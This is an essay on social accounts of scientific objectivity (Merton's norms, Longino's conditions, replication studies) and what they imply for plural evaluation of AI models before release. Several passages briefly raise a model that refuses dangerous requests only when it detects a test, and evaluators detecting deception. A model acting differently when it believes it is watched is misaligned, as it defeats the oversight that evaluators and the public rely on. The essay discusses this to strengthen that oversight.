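# Scientific objectivity through diverse critics, and what it implies for AI oversight

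## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Suppose an AI company has trained a new model and must decide whether it is safe to release. The company can hire the best evaluator in the field and treat that person's verdict as final, or it can spend the same money on several evaluators who are each a little less good but who differ in training, methods and interests, and treat no single verdict as final. Which arrangement will be right more often?

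A well-known line of thought in the philosophy and sociology of science favours hiring several. It holds that individual scientists are never free of bias, and that science owes its objectivity to scientists with different assumptions criticising one another. The sociologist Robert Merton and the philosophers Helen Longino and Philip Kitcher each developed an account of science along these lines. There are gaps in the inference from this idea to AI oversight, which means examining AI systems and their developers so that someone finds the faults and acts on them. The inference is that plural oversight, by several parties none of which alone decides what is true of the system, should work better than a single evaluator, meaning one person, organisation or model whose verdict is final. Explaining the gaps requires some terms.

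Companies already use a mixture of evaluators. Their own safety teams test models during development. Outside organisations that specialise in testing advanced models, such as METR and Apollo Research, also run experiments, and a few work as embedded evaluators, with access inside the company similar to an employee's. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test some models too. AI judges do much of the routine grading. These are AI models that assess another model's output or behaviour, and they can process far more text than people can. But the company usually makes the release decision itself, and even a large group of evaluators may think alike, or nobody may be required to answer their criticisms.

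### What "objective" can mean

Someone who calls a safety verdict objective may mean that the model really is safe, whatever anybody thinks, that the evaluator was detached and had no stake in the answer, or that the verdict came from a procedure that gave other people a proper chance to find fault with it. The third meaning is social objectivity, which is a property of how a community criticises and revises its claims, not of one person's mind.

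Everyone ultimately wants correspondence to fact, but it is useless as a test of objectivity. In *Values and Objectivity*, the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen reports that philosophers of science almost unanimously reject this account, partly because it seems to require what Thomas Nagel called a "view from nowhere". In the release decision, people need a verdict on safety because they can't check directly whether the system is safe, so they can't test the verdict by comparing it with the fact.

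Detachment at least gives people something to aim for. Its strict form is the value-free ideal, under which moral, social and political values must not influence how people gather evidence or accept hypotheses. The best-known objection is the argument from inductive risk. Evidence is never complete, so anyone accepting a hypothesis must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. An evaluator is right to demand stronger evidence of safety from a model that might help someone build a biological weapon than from one that might produce poor writing, and that decision depends on values. A simpler problem is that even a perfectly sincere person can have assumptions that sincerity won't reveal.

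Social objectivity requires less of individuals than detached objectivity does. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to the people whose ratings companies use to train language models. They argue that each rater need not be balanced, because several raters who each have a definite point of view can together produce balanced output. This is a philosophical argument, not an experimental finding, but it shows how much the two senses differ, since a panel of partisans could be objective in the social sense.

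These three senses are a simplification. The philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes eight in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2013, first published in 2004) and sorts them by where one has to look to check them. Douglas's examples come from laboratories and daily life; those below apply the senses to AI models.

| Where to look | Sense | What one checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
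| Dealings with the world | Manipulable | Whether people can use the result as a tool to get further results | Engineers switch off the part of a model that supposedly produces a behaviour, and the behaviour stops |
| Dealings with the world | Convergent | Whether independent methods give the same result | Conversation tests and inspection of the model's internal workings both point to deception |
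| One person's reasoning | Detached | Whether wishes have taken the place of evidence | A tester who wants the launch to go ahead still reports the failed test |
| One person's reasoning | Value-free | Whether any values entered the reasoning | A tester tries to set a pass mark without considering what a wrong pass would cost |
| One person's reasoning | Value-neutral | Whether the position is balanced across a range of values | A review gives fair weight to fears of misuse and to complaints of overcaution |
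| A group's process | Procedural | Whether the outcome is the same whoever carries out the process | A multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key |
| A group's process | Concordant | Whether people agree when someone simply polls them | Five reviewers, working apart, all mark the same answer as dangerous |
| A group's process | Interactive | Whether people have argued their disagreements through | The reviewers challenge one another's reading of the answer |

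All eight senses come in degrees, and Douglas argues that none reduces to another. Two of the differences matter a good deal for AI oversight. First, a single evaluator can achieve convergent objectivity by using several independent methods. Second, a procedure that removes individual judgment does not remove values, because somebody chose the test's questions and pass mark, and those choices apply to every model that takes it.

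Koskinen thinks there is more unity here than Douglas allows. In *Defending a Risk Account of Scientific Objectivity*, Koskinen (2018) argues that when we call something objective, we are saying that we rely on it and that others should too, because we believe something has averted important epistemic risks (risks of error in the pursuit of knowledge) that arise from our own imperfections. On this account, each recognised sense of objectivity refers to either such a risk or a way of averting one. For instance, detachment guards against wishful thinking, and a fixed procedure guards against the quirks of whoever carries it out.

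In a later paper Koskinen adds that precautions against individual quirks do nothing about collective bias, a slant that a whole research community shares, possibly without anyone noticing. If every tester at a company has learned the same wrong lesson about how models fail, replacing one tester with another will not help. Koskinen also concedes that the account by itself doesn't identify which risks are important or which precautions work. Some philosophers would drop the word "objective" altogether. Ian Hacking thought that it mostly serves to put a statement beyond criticism. The risk account is a decent answer to Hacking because it replaces a term of praise with questions that evidence can help answer: which mistakes is a single evaluator likely to make, and would differing evaluators prevent or repeat them?

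### Reliability and evidence

The company wants reliability from its evaluators, meaning the rate at which a procedure's verdicts are correct. If a review process judges a hundred models and ninety of the verdicts turn out to be correct, its reliability on those models is 90 per cent. A procedure can be objective in several of Douglas's senses and still have low reliability. For example, every laboratory may run the same automatic test and get the same score, while the test misses the one behaviour that matters.

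Heterogeneity is how much evaluators differ in their assumptions, methods, interests or training, not how many of them there are. A chemist and a computer-security specialist are more heterogeneous than two chemists from the same laboratory.

The reason to expect diverse critics to help comes from two ideas about evidence, background assumptions and underdetermination. A background assumption is a belief that links data to a hypothesis but that those data do not themselves settle. An evaluator who sees a model refuse a thousand dangerous requests in tests, and infers that it would refuse them from real criminals, assumes that the model behaves the same way in use. Underdetermination occurs when the same data fit more than one hypothesis. The thousand refusals are equally consistent with a harmless model and with one that refuses only when a request looks like a test.

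The refusals are consistent with both hypotheses, so which one an evaluator accepts depends on their background assumptions. An evaluator who has never thought of the less comfortable hypothesis will not notice that anything is missing. Longino based her account of objectivity on this point and gave four conditions under which a community's criticism can expose such assumptions. A good evaluator working alone may still think of both and disguise the tests, which would produce new data that distinguish the two hypotheses. The case for several evaluators is that someone is more likely to think of the less comfortable hypothesis, though that depends on who the evaluators are.

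### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Several evaluators are better than one" can mean three different things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

One claim is that several evaluators of the same kind are better than one, because a careless reading or an unlucky sample matters less. For example, the same AI judge can be run ten times and the most common verdict taken. This reduces the effect of the judge's random errors, but not of errors it makes every time.

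A separate claim is that a group of different evaluators is better than a group of similar ones of the same size. Diversity should reduce correlated error, the tendency of evaluators to be wrong on the same cases. González Barman and colleagues describe a case where a developer had many evaluators but not much variety among them. To train InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for agreement in flagging sensitive speech and in ranking the model's answers. In a voluntary survey, nearly nine in ten of those who answered held a university degree, and none was 65 or older. Selecting for agreement makes sense if the aim is consistent data, but it also makes raters more likely to overlook the same things.

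The same paper gives an example from primatology. Primatologists long explained social hierarchies mainly by what male animals did, and the neglect of the females' active role became apparent only when more women entered the field. This suggests that diverse critics help, but the women also increased the number of researchers, and a single episode can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of numbers.

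The remaining claim is that critics who answer one another are better than critics who vote. The same evaluators take part in both cases, and only what they do changes. This is the difference between concordant and interactive objectivity. A poll, as Douglas points out, involves no discussion, whereas interactive objectivity requires participants to argue until they find the source of their disagreement. Suppose four reviewers would pass a model and one would fail it. A majority vote would pass the model, but in a discussion the dissenter can show the other four a transcript they skipped, which may change their minds.

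They may also wear the dissenter down. Agreement among people who have not conferred is informative because each of them could have reached a different verdict. Once they have talked, five matching verdicts may just reflect the influence of one persuasive colleague. Discussion also needs shared standards, and Douglas sees a deep tension between these and the diversity that makes argument worthwhile. A high bar for competence keeps out people who can't follow the discussion, but also some of those most likely to question what everyone else takes for granted. An oversight arrangement designed to satisfy one of these claims can therefore conflict with another.

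### Mill, Peirce and Popper

All three claims have a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces the study of science as a social activity back at least to John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper. These philosophers all made critical exchange between people central to knowledge, but they disagreed about its purpose.

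Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that people are fallible, and that their judgment deserves confidence only because they can correct their mistakes. They do so by discussion and experience together, since few facts "tell their own story". A person earns confidence by seeking out objections from every side, and may then rightly prefer their own judgment to that of any multitude that has not done so. Mill has little faith in numbers alone. People who doubt their own judgment rely on the agreement of "the world", which in practice means their own party, church or class, and the accidents that make someone a Churchman in London would have made the same person a Buddhist in Peking. Mill therefore gives little support to the claim that many are better than one, and could accept a single evaluator who had actually sought out critics.

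Mill also considers the objection that people have to act and can't wait for certainty, which a company with a release date could also raise. He replies that it is reasonable to act on an opinion when everyone has had the opportunity to refute it and nobody has managed to, but not to assume the opinion is true in order to prevent its refutation. By Mill's reasoning, a company may release a model on fallible evidence, but it has no right to be confident that the model is safe if it has kept critics away.

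In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), Peirce argues against Descartes, who placed the final test of certainty in the individual mind. "To make single individuals absolute judges of truth is most pernicious," Peirce writes. In the successful sciences a theory stays on probation until investigators agree, and if disciplined and candid people examine it and refuse to accept it, its author ought to begin to doubt it. Peirce adds that reasoning should resemble a cable, whose fibres may be slender as long as they are numerous and closely connected, and not a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. He is describing arguments, but the image also applies to evaluators, with the same limitation that a cable is strong only if its fibres do not all fail under the same strain. Much of its strength therefore depends on variety, which Peirce asks for as well as number.

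Peirce also held that truth is the opinion on which all who investigate will ultimately agree. Even if he was right, this is of little use to a company that has to decide this month, because the investigators may not agree by then.

Popper argues that scientific objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists", not from individual scientists trying to be objective (*The Open Society and Its Enemies*, transcribed in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity*, 2016). Even if a scientist is quite certain of a theory, the critics are competitors who will take that certainty as a challenge. Their disputes don't become mere quarrels because criticism is more or less free and all sides accept public experience as the arbiter, meaning observations and experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat.

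The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Popper, for whom criticism serves to eliminate false theories, with Mill, for whom it improves beliefs and the reasons for them. An evaluator following Popper would only show that the company's argument for safety fails, while one following Mill would help to produce a better argument. The same entry points out that Popper is too optimistic about repetition, since scientists repeat only some experiments and accept many results on trust. With AI models, an outsider also needs the company to grant access to the model before repeating its experiment, an obstacle that Popper's physicists seldom faced.

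## Organized skepticism: Merton's account of how scientists police one another

Popper assumed that scientists would check their rivals' work. A few years earlier, Merton had tried to explain what keeps scientists honest while they compete. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) treats science as an institution whose norms serve its goal of extending certified knowledge. Nobody had written these norms down as a code, so Merton inferred them from scientists' customs, their writings on the scientific spirit and their indignation when a colleague broke the rules.

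### The four norms

Under universalism, scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria set in advance and ignore the race, nationality, religion or class of whoever makes it. Merton, writing in wartime, noted that no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the Haber process, the method of making ammonia named after a German chemist of Jewish descent. The norm also applies to careers. When the Royal Society wanted to exclude John Graunt, a tradesman who did early work in population statistics, Charles II told the Society to admit any more such tradesmen it could find.

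Merton uses "communism" to mean that the whole scientific community owns its findings in common. Later writers usually call this norm communality or communalism. The discoverer keeps only the credit, which is why scientists quarrel so bitterly over who was first. Secrecy breaks the norm even when the motive is innocent. People admired Henry Cavendish for his talent, and perhaps for his modesty, but they also thought him selfish for leaving important discoveries unpublished.

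Disinterestedness means that scientists do not bend their results to their own advantage. Merton describes it as something the institution expects of scientists, whatever they want, and distinguishes it from altruism.

Organized skepticism is the duty to suspend judgment and examine beliefs by empirical and logical criteria. Of Merton's norms, it seems the closest to AI oversight, yet he gives it only two paragraphs, mostly about the trouble scientists get into when they examine things that churches, governments or businesses would rather they left alone. He doesn't say who should criticise whom, how often, or whether the person criticised has to reply. His remarks on how scientists check one another come earlier, under disinterestedness.

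The norms depend on one another. Skepticism depends on communism because nobody can check a result that its discoverer has kept private. It also depends on universalism, without which scientists could dismiss a sound objection because a foreigner or a tradesman had raised it. Since credit is all that a discoverer gets to keep, an ambitious scientist has to publish, which exposes the work to rivals.

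### Honest conduct from ordinary motives

Merton believed that fraud was virtually absent from the history of science. He found no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than anyone else, though some people credit their personal integrity for the absence of fraud. He thought it more plausible that scientists have the usual mixture of motives but work under unusual control. Other experts can verify their results, so their work is "subject to rigorous policing", perhaps more than in any other field. A scientist might well be tempted to beat a rival by cheating, but would have little opportunity to get away with it.

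This idea is encouraging for AI oversight because it doesn't depend on anyone having an unusually good character. The people testing a model may want it to launch, and may want promotions and bonuses. On Merton's account, they will still report a failed test if competent outsiders can repeat it and hiding it would ruin them.

The control has to come from people who can judge the work. Merton compares scientists with doctors and lawyers, whose clients often can't tell good service from bad. Scientists deal mainly with one another and so have less chance to exploit ignorance. Merton expects abuses of expert authority and the growth of pseudo-science when scientists address laymen instead and control by qualified peers stops working. To someone without training, a totalitarian spokesman's theory of race and a newspaper report on the expanding universe look equally scientific, and the theory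 of race may be easier to believe because it is closer to common prejudice. A developer addresses laymen in the same way when it uses evidence that no outside expert has examined to assure customers and legislators that a model is safe.

How much policing is needed to deter fraud depends on how a scientist's loss if caught compares with the gain from faking. Suppose a scientist would gain G from an undetected fake result and lose L if caught, and the chance of being caught is p. Faking benefits the scientist on average when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, that is, when p is less than G/(G + L). A one-in-ten chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive if the loss is nine times the gain, but the chance has to be one in two if the loss only equals the gain.

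The philosopher David Hull later relied on similar incentives, arguing that scientists have too much reputation at stake to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this works only if detection is likely, and points out that it took twelve years to debunk Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claims of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Fear of exposure may stop scientists from lying, but no penalty can stop them from making mistakes they don't know about, so somebody has to check for those.

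### What scientists say they do

Critics soon asked whether real scientists behave like this. Stehr (1978), in *The Ethos of Science Revisited*, sorts the criticisms into four kinds, including doubts about whether the norms govern scientists' conduct and whether they are closely related to the growth of knowledge.

The best-known challenge to Merton on how scientists behave came from Ian Mitroff, who studied scientists working on the Apollo missions. *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* describes how he interviewed more than 40 of them four times each between Apollo 11 and Apollo 16, and asked which colleagues were most likely to cling to their pet hypotheses about the moon whatever the data showed. They repeatedly named the same three scientists, whose positions, in their view, had barely changed over three years of new evidence. They also rated these three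 among the most creative people in the programme.

Nearly all the interviewees laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer. Several thought bias was useful because it gives people the energy to do difficult work and ensures that somebody argues each side. Mitroff granted that some of this may be rationalisation, and one interviewee warned that lunar physics was unusual in having more theorists than experimenters. But Mitroff concluded that scientists test ideas mainly by attacking one another's, and that objectivity might be possible because of their strong feelings, not despite them.

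So far this does little harm to Merton, who never supposed that scientists were dispassionate. Mitroff's further claim is more awkward. Mitroff (1974), in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists*, argues that science has a second set of norms opposed to the first, and that it seems to need both. PSU Psychology's *Scientific norms and counter-norms* reproduces his list, from which these four pairs come:

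| Merton's norm | Mitroff's counternorm |
|---|---|
| Universalism: judge the claim, whoever makes it | Particularism: give priority to the work of certain scientists |
| Communism: share findings fully and openly | Solitariness: keep control of one's discoveries, so that secrecy becomes a moral act |
| Disinterestedness: serve the scientific community | Interestedness: serve one's own circle of colleagues |
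| Organized skepticism: doubt one's own findings as well as other people's | Organized dogmatism: believe one's own findings completely and doubt everyone else's |

Merton relied on scientists to punish colleagues for secrecy, but they won't do so if they regard it as proper conduct rather than a vice.

In *Normative dissonance in science*, Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007) surveyed 3,247 scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to find out how common such conduct is. They asked about Merton's four norms and two others, self-governance and judging research by quality, and paired each with a counternorm. According to the summary in *What Is Ethical Research?* (Christensen, Freese and Miguel, 2019), about 90 per cent of respondents endorsed the norms more than the counternorms, and 60 to 70 per cent said their own behaviour mostly followed the norms. Only 5 to 10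 per cent thought the same of other scientists, while 60 to 75 per cent thought others mostly followed the counternorms.

These can't all be accurate descriptions of the same profession. Christensen and colleagues tend to trust the gloomy answers about other people, for the same reason that economists studying corruption ask firms what bribes similar firms pay. But people can also be too cynical about their colleagues. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* reports that its respondents underestimated how many others in their discipline had posted data or code online. About half of the scientists Anderson and colleagues approached did not respond, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

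The survey also worded its counternorm to disinterestedness as researchers competing for funding and recognition, which Merton regarded as normal. So some of the apparent failure to live up to his norms is behavior he never denied. That isn't true of the counternorms of secrecy and of spending a career promoting one's own findings. The published totals combine all six pairs, so they don't show how much each contributed.

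Two of the survey's comparisons bear directly on AI companies. Scientists in more competitive fields reported more behaviour contrary to the norms, and those in for-profit firms reported less adherence to the norms than academics did. Popper expected rivals to expose one another's errors, but these answers suggest that rivalry also makes people secretive, and rivals can't expose errors in work they haven't seen.

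### How much checking takes place

Few scientists are paid to repeat other people's work, though Merton wrote as if checking were routine. The Dutch Research Council became the first national research funder to offer grants for replication only ten years ago, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Christensen and colleagues recount that the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who committed fraud repeatedly, compared working unmonitored to having a cookie jar on his desk.

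When researchers do organise checks on a large scale, many published results fail. The largest recent effort in the social and behavioural sciences is SCORE, an American programme involving 865 researchers. As part of it, Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested claims from 164 papers with independent data. The typical replication was large enough that it would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. About 49 per cent of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant result with the same pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

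It is safer to conclude that the published effects were, on the whole, too large than that half of the original claims were false. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions of success, which gave rates from about 29 to 75 per cent, and they had selected only positive results, which tend to shrink when retested. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, shows that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle the matter. Combining each pair of studies, with corrections for bias in the original, gave evidence of some effect in 59 to 81 per cent of cases, but the estimated effects were much closer to those in the replications than to those in the originals.

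Peer review, in which a journal asks a few experts to read a paper before publication, had not prevented this. Reviewers often disagree about the same manuscript, and another part of SCORE suggests why. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, making their own reasonable choices of method. They reached the original conclusion 74 per cent of the time, but only 34 per cent of the reanalyses gave the same result within a narrow margin. These analysts differed even though they had the data, and a reviewer who sees only the manuscript has less evidence to judge from.

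The experts often had a good idea which findings were weak. When SCORE asked people to predict which claims would replicate, the best-performing measures were right 76 per cent of the time for groups that discussed the claims and 78 per cent for prediction markets, where participants bet on the outcome. Scientists were skeptical enough when asked, but they had little organisation for turning their doubts into tests.

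### Why scrutiny requires openness

The same programme provides the best evidence for Merton's link between skepticism and communism. The simplest check on a paper is to run the same analysis on the same data and see whether the reported numbers come out. For most papers outsiders could not even try, since data were available for only 24 per cent of a sample of 600. Among the 143 papers that they did test, success depended heavily on what the original researchers had shared:

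| What the checkers had | Same result, at least approximately | Exactly the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Only public sources from which to rebuild the data | 38% | 11% |

Part of this gap may exist because careful researchers are more willing to share. Part of it surely comes from mistakes that the checkers made in rebuilding the data, which are not the original researchers' fault. But secrecy is why the checkers had to rebuild the data, and it also makes disagreements hard to settle. When a checker without the original files gets a different answer, the original researchers can always reply that the checker did it wrong, and nobody can tell who is right. If the checker had the files, there would be something definite to investigate.

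Sharing only the final dataset is not enough either. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report on 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58 per cent of them from the final, cleaned dataset, but only 28 per cent from the raw data. Most of the difficulty lay in the earlier steps, such as deciding which observations to exclude and how to construct the variables.

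An AI developer makes similar choices before it reports a safety score. Its staff decide which test conversations to discard as faulty and how to grade the rest. An outsider who receives only the graded results can check the arithmetic, but needs the conversations themselves to check the staff's judgment.

### Norms that people often break

Merton's defenders have a reply to this, which he began himself. In 1914, ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed a patriotic manifesto, and scientists on both sides of the war went on to accuse the enemy's scientists of bias and dishonesty. These scientists were breaking the norm of universalism, but their accusations also affirmed it, because national bias is a fault only by that standard. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* (Bray and von Storch, 2014) quotes the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's more general point that norms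 are "standards by which actual behavior is judged", not the behaviour itself.

*Merton Redux*, a recent article in Issues in Science and Technology, defends the norms as a prescription for how a democracy should organise research, while conceding that sociologists since the 1970s have successfully attacked them as a description of scientists. On this reading, the norms survive in institutions, through peer review and through rules against conflicts of interest at agencies such as NIH and NASA, whatever individual scientists do.

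The reply is right that a rule 90 per cent of people endorse is still a norm even if many of them break it. Reformers can appeal to such a norm. Journals that now require authors to share their data, for example, are asking scientists to do what most of them already say they should.

But it doesn't rescue Merton's explanation. He attributed the rarity of fraud to scientists actually policing one another, and an ideal that nobody enforces can't explain that rarity. Fraud may not even be rare. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* cites a meta-analysis in which over 14 per cent of scientists said that they had witnessed serious misconduct by colleagues. Several of them may have witnessed the same case, so this isn't the proportion who commit misconduct, but it is hard to reconcile with a "virtual absence" of fraud.

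It remains plausible that people with ordinary motives will report honestly if others can check their work and a false report would hurt them more than it helps them. The evidence since 1942 mostly shows how often science fails to meet those conditions.

### Checkers who think alike

None of this requires the checkers to have different points of view. Merton wanted scientific careers open to everyone with talent because excluding people wastes ability, not because a tradesman or a foreigner would notice different things. He comes closest to saying they would in a footnote he added after the war. There he grants that a nation's culture may make its scientists sensitive to some problems and not to others, but insists that the criteria for judging an answer do not depend on national taste.

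Like-minded scientists could therefore follow all four norms perfectly (publish everything, ignore one another's rank and nationality, punish every fraud and test every claim by agreed criteria) and still share a background assumption that none of them had thought to question. Longino wrote her conditions for effective criticism with that danger in mind.

For an AI company choosing its evaluators, Merton's argument supports letting competent outsiders repeat the tests, giving them the material they need, and attaching serious consequences to false reports. It counts against letting a developer redact what evaluators find. It gives no reason to prefer five evaluators with different outlooks to five with the same one. Merton would have had more confidence in one evaluator who published everything than in five who had to keep their evidence secret.

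## Transformative criticism: Longino's conditions for objectivity

Contrary to Merton, Longino thinks a nation's culture can affect how its scientists judge answers, because they can't reach a conclusion from data and logic alone. She set out her account in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and revised it in later papers and in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002).

### From data to communities

The argument starts from a gap between data and hypotheses. A hypothesis usually covers cases that nobody has observed, but Longino is more interested in how the two differ in content. The data may be a correlation between a hormone and a kind of behaviour, while the hypothesis is that the hormone causes the behaviour. *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) argues that no purely formal rule leads from the data to the hypothesis, because the data contain only the correlation.

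Background assumptions connect evidence to hypotheses. Someone who takes a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour as evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour assumes that hormones regulate the processes in which they occur. Someone who thinks that hormone levels are an effect of those processes will take the same correlation as evidence for a different hypothesis. Without some assumption, the correlation isn't evidence for either hypothesis, which is a stronger claim than saying that assumptions influence how people judge evidence.

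If everyone shares an assumption, an argument that relies on it looks complete. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, adds that a community with a good system of criticism may even strengthen its shared assumptions. Because they have survived in a system that removes bad ideas, they seem to have been tested, although nobody has tested them.

For example, *Feminism and Philosophy of Science* (Potter, 2006) recounts Longino's analysis of hormone research by Anke Ehrhardt and colleagues. Ehrhardt's team studied girls whose adrenal glands had exposed them to high levels of androgens before birth. Most of the girls reportedly preferred active outdoor play and male playmates. Ehrhardt inferred that the hormones had influenced their behaviour, partly because rats that received extra androgens before birth fought more in laboratory cages. Comparing fighting in a cage to playing outdoors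 depends on already sorting behaviour into male and female kinds, and the comparison seemed obvious because most people sorted it that way.

Longino thinks some inferences in the field are stronger. She calls the hypothesis that testosterone produces the male sex organs "as unassailable as biochemical theory itself", because reproductive anatomy is similar across mammals. That inference needs assumptions too, but they belong to a well-established theory.

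The next step in the argument is that exposing a shared assumption takes critics who don't share it. People do sometimes discover their own assumptions, often after a surprising experiment, so this step is false if it means that nobody ever can. The philosopher Justin Biddle raises a related objection. He argues that Longino's scientists have to be completely open to criticism, and that people as open as that could criticise their own beliefs without anyone's help. Eigi (2015), in *On the social nature of objectivity*, replies that even completely open people need a community to maintain objectivity.

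Eigi seems right about this, because being willing to give up an assumption is different from noticing it. It is enough for Longino's argument that outsiders are much more likely to notice it.

On Longino's account, objectivity belongs to communities and comes in degrees, depending on how widely and how deeply their members criticise one another's claims. She considers a claim justified in a narrow sense if it has survived criticism from every perspective inside a community, and in a broad sense if it has also survived criticism from outside. The outsiders who could expose an assumption may live far away or not have been born yet, so any community's assumptions are only provisionally legitimate.

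### The chipped stones

Longino's example from human evolution shows how much can depend on an assumption. Researchers have fossil bones and teeth, and chipped stones that early humans apparently used as tools. They have to infer who used the stones, and for what. Two accounts use the same objects:

| | Man the hunter | Woman the gatherer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour drove the change | Men's, as they took up hunting | Women's, as they needed more food when grassland replaced forest |
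| What the stones were for | Killing animals and preparing the meat | Softening hard fibres and crushing seed pods |
| Which living people serve as the model | Contemporary hunting peoples | Gatherers in contemporary hunter-gatherer societies |
| What else the behaviour is supposed to explain | Larger brains, cooperation, language | Larger brains, cooperation, language |

According to Scientific American's *The Theory That Men Evolved to Hunt and Women Evolved to Gather*, the first account rose to prominence in 1968 with *Man the Hunter*, a collection of papers edited by Richard Lee and Irven DeVore. Its supporters and opponents could both cite the stones as evidence. If hunting by men was the crucial adaptation, the stones show men inventing weapons, and if gathering by women was, they show women adding stone tools to the ones they already made from softer materials. Better data would only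 partly help, because microscopic wear can sometimes show whether an edge cut meat or plants, but not whether a man or a woman held it.

The second account also relies on an assumption about the sexes, so it didn't prove the first one wrong. But it exposed the first one's assumption, and people could then look for evidence about it. Zihlman (2012), in *The Real Females of Human Evolution*, recalls that researchers knew little about female primates when woman the gatherer first appeared. In the following decades they learned that female chimpanzees use tools, hunt, teach the next generation, and bring their habits with them when they join neighbouring communities. These findings make it harder to assume that tool use began with male hunters, though they don't establish who chipped the stones.

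The example supports Longino's account well because the critics improved the research without having to be right. It is weaker evidence that criticism works quickly.

### Venues

Discussion can also just spread one persuasive person's views, so Longino wants "genuine and mutual checks". She says a community must meet four conditions to have them: recognised venues for criticism, uptake of that criticism, public standards, and equality of intellectual authority.

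Venues are public forums in which people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. Without them, objections don't reach the people who need to hear them. IAI's *The myth of man the hunter* reports that critics of the man the hunter theory often published in new feminist journals such as *Signs* instead of the leading anthropological and scientific ones, which limited their ability to dislodge the theory. So to tell whether a community meets the condition, one has to check whether objections appear where the original claims appeared, or at least where the people who made those claims will read them, and not just count forums.

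Longino also regards good criticism as no less valuable than original research. If a field gives jobs and prizes only for new findings, few people will have much reason to use its forums for criticism.

Peer review is supposed to be the standard venue for transformative criticism. In Longino's view, its purpose is to bring another point of view to the work as well as to check that the data seem right. Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, surveyed the editors of 25 general philosophy journals and received 17 replies. Half of the editors gave some thought to finding a reviewer whose views opposed the author's, and about 63 per cent sometimes decided on the basis of a single review. A single sympathetic reviewer may be good at finding errors of reasoning but is unlikely to question an assumption shared with the author.

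### Uptake: how much change is enough?

Longino requires a community's beliefs and theories to change over time in response to criticism. She says that tolerating dissent is not enough, because a community can let critics speak and then carry on as before. Without this uptake, criticism only lets dissenters vent their frustration, and errors survive even after somebody has pointed them out.

The condition's wording creates a difficulty, though, because critics are often wrong. If a community has a true theory and answers every objection to it, its belief in the theory shouldn't change. Taken literally, the condition would count this lack of change against the community.

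Longino later adds that showing an assumption lacks firm support doesn't oblige a community to abandon it, only to acknowledge that it could be otherwise and stop placing excessive confidence in it. The community is obliged to abandon the assumption when it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's values, goals or other assumptions. Lee and Schunn count new data, reasons and arguments as uptake of criticism, as well as modified beliefs. On this reading, a community that runs a new experiment because of an objection has responded properly, even if its theory passes.

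This suggests asking, as a rough test, what would be different if the critics had kept quiet. Somebody should be able to point to an experiment, correction, qualification or loss of confidence that the criticism brought about. A polite reply that restates the original argument doesn't count. Not every scientist has to change their mind, because uptake is something the community does. The three Apollo scientists who clung to their hypotheses about the moon did no harm by this standard as long as their colleagues adjusted.

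By this test, anthropology's response to the critics of man the hunter is mixed. The research Zihlman describes is valuable uptake. But National Geographic's *Prehistoric female hunter discovery upends gender role assumptions* quotes the researcher Geller as saying that most people who study hunter-gatherers still presume a rigid division of labour between the sexes. When they find women buried with hunting tools, Geller adds, "usually they don't say anything".

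A change of belief also doesn't always mean that people have weighed the criticism. Many people took a recent paper in the journal *PLOS One* to show that women in hunter-gatherer societies hunt as much as men do, and the media drew sweeping conclusions about prehistory from it. An anthropologist with long experience of such societies told the anthropology magazine Sapiens that this was "a weird thing to do". A field could swing from one popular story to its opposite and appear very responsive to criticism. It matters whether people changed their minds because of the objections, and whether they then examined the new story as hard as they had examined the old one.

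### Public standards

Critics need public standards to appeal to. If an evaluator objects that a company's tests are too easy, and the company has never said what the tests are meant to establish, it can dismiss the objection as a matter of taste. For Longino, public standards oblige members of a community to attend to criticism that bears on its goals, and excuse them from attending to criticism that doesn't. A community meets the condition of public standards if an outsider can find out in advance what would count against a claim and then hold members to it, even without accepting all of the standards.

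Longino does not regard the standards as neutral. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, simplicity, breadth of scope and fruitfulness as the values scientists use to choose between theories. Longino used feminist writing about science to compile a different list, which keeps accuracy but replaces simplicity, for example, with a preference for theories that recognise several different kinds of cause or entity. Anyone who prefers simple theories is relying on a background assumption that the world is simple. So critics may challenge the standards too, though only some at a time.

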